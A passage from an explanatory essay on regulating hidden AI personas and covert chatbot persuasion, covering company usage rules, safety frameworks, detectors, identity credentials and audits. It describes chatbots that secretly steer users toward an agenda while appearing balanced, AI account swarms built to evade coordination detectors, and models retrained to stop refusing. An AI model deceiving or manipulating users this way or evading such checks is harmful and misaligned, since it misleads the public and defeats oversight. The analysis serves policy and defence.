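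This reply works better for a plain AI label than for the European guidance on agents. Suppose an exiled activist uses an agent to answer questions about prisons in her home country. Labelling the agent as an AI puts her in no danger, but naming her as the person it acts for could endanger her family. A rule for political speech could require everyone to label their agents as AI, but require only governments, companies and registered campaigns to say that an agent acts for them. It should also require a court order before anyone unmasks an account.

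Such a rule would allow some deception, since a labelled AI could still speak for an unnamed operator. The rule seems worthwhile anyway, because readers would at least know not to treat the AI's life story as testimony.

### What AI companies and platforms forbid

AI companies can set stricter rules than a government could. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for impersonation, manipulation, deception, political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but still prohibits deceptive political uses and voter targeting. It also requires businesses to disclose that their public-facing chatbots are AI. Google's generative AI policy, updated in December 2024, forbids impersonating someone or presenting AI output as solely human work in order to deceive people.

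A hidden persona would probably break all three companies' rules, but the rules differ on honest campaigning. A party that ran a clearly labelled chatbot for its candidate would break OpenAI's rules but not Google's ban on misrepresentation. Google's rules allow exceptions for scientific work, so a researcher might get permission where a campaigner couldn't.

AI models can't reliably enforce company rules on hidden personas, because the models depend on what the operator tells them. The Zurich researchers, for example, falsely told their models that the Reddit users had consented. Companies therefore also look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic found many of the campaigns they exposed in 2026.

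The companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous enough to require special precautions. These frameworks differ widely on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Anthropic's framework has concentrated on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research.

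OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change, because a hidden campaign also depends on accounts and an audience, which a test of the model before release can't measure. But usage rules work only while the company controls access to the model, and a test before release can still help it decide whether to release the model at all. Schroeder and colleagues want standard persuasion tests for all leading models, with published scores. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

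Even Google DeepMind's threshold is too high to cover an ordinary persona campaign. The Zurich personas, for example, ran on models from 2024 that nobody considered catastrophically persuasive.

Social media platforms control the accounts that hidden personas use. Meta bans what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts are central to an effort to manipulate public debate, and X also prohibits deceptive accounts and artificial amplification. These rules apply whether a person or a model writes the posts, so a platform can remove a fake teacher's account without proving that AI runs it. The EU's AI Act doesn't make a platform responsible for labelling other people's AI posts just because it carries them. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve labels and help users notice them, though the Digital Services Act imposes separate duties on the largest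 platforms.

### Can anyone spot the accounts?

People are unreliable at spotting bots even in games where that is the goal, and forum readers have less reason to look. Readers may also see only one comment, while a platform can compare thousands of accounts by when they post, how they connect to the internet and whom they support.

Software for detecting coordination usually looks for accounts that behave too much alike, so a swarm of AI accounts that behave differently from one another could evade it. Schroeder and colleagues propose running simulated swarms on a copy of a platform's network before each election to find out what the detectors miss. They also suggest an optional "AI shield", a program on the user's own device that labels or hides suspicious posts.

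False alarms would be a serious problem for any such tool. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 accounts are hidden personas, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of real users. It would flag 900 personas and 1,980 real users, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real users. That may be good enough for deciding which accounts to investigate, but not for banning them automatically or publicly labelling them as bots.

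Sharing evidence between companies would help, since a campaign may use one company's model to write its posts and another's platform to publish them. Schroeder and colleagues want a UN-backed observatory to collect anonymised warning signs, confirm incidents and keep a public record of them. The observatory would need protection from governments that might want their own campaigns left out of the record.

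### Proving that a user is human

Platforms could instead ask everyone to prove they are human. A phone number is weak proof, since verifications for 1,000 accounts can cost as little as $80. Identity documents or eye scans would cost an operator far more. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that someone can hijack a verified account.

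How much anonymity people lose to an identity check depends on its design. If a forum keeps a copy of each member's passport, an abuse survivor has to trust it not to leak her name. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, describes a less intrusive method. A trusted body checks once that someone is a real person and issues her a limited number of digital credentials. She can then use cryptography to show a website that she holds one without revealing who she is, and websites can't link her accounts with each other.

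Requiring each account to have a credential showing that it belongs to a real person would make it difficult for one operator to run 1,000 accounts, which is the main danger from a fake crowd. It wouldn't show who wrote a comment, because a verified person can paste in a model's text or rent out their credential. If renting one cost $20, those 1,000 accounts would cost $20,000 instead of $80, which would stop a hobbyist but not a government. People who couldn't get a credential, or didn't trust the body issuing it, would be excluded from the discussion.

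### Auditing chatbots and teaching their users

Outside audits are better suited to a labelled chatbot with a secret agenda, because an auditor knows which system to question. Some slants need no audit. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode that Velez and colleagues cite as an example of blatant steering. Their own chatbot was subtler. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 20 similar conversations would have had about a 50% chance of seeing the subject at all:

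1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

With 100 conversations, the chance rises to about 97%. But even several mentions might not reveal the slant. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so an auditor who averaged its answers might conclude that it was balanced. To detect the slant, auditors would have to create test users with known opinions and compare what the chatbot told each one, or get access to the hidden instructions.

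Velez and colleagues argue that a company would need to persuade people openly to change many minds, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. This is less reassuring for forums, where a persona can argue openly and hide only that it is an AI.

Users can also learn to protect themselves. A short AI-literacy lesson like the one Orchinik and Rand tested in 2026 is cheap and can help even if the operator ignores every law. But forum users would have to remember it weeks later and apply it to someone who seemed to be a person. They could also use the idea that any stranger may be a bot as an excuse to ignore a real teacher. A lesson about checking claims is therefore safer than one about spotting machines, and it also protects people from human liars.

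### Models outside company control

An operator can avoid AI companies' rules by downloading a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and running it on private computers. The company that made the model can't read the operator's prompts or close an account, and the operator can remove the watermark or train the model to stop refusing requests. IntelEye's accounts ran on such a model.

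Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open-source systems, but the Commission's guidelines distinguish a complete system from a component such as a model. A developer that only releases model weights doesn't have to build in disclosure, though the Commission encourages it to help. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a working persona, and covert operators are the least likely to comply.

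EU rules formally cover operators abroad if they intend their output for people in the EU. In practice, a regulator can fine a company only if it can identify the company and collect the money. The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites has an address and clients in Europe, so the threat of a €15 million fine could deter it, but Russian state media contractors have little reason to worry about one.

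Even an operator with its own model needs accounts, phone numbers and often advertising, and usually buys them from someone else. Schroeder and colleagues consider regulating this market a key priority. Investigators can trace payments and shut down sellers without judging anyone's opinions or deciding whether a machine wrote a particular comment. New sellers would appear, and governments can set up their own supply, but each fake account would cost more, which would most affect campaigns that need thousands of them.
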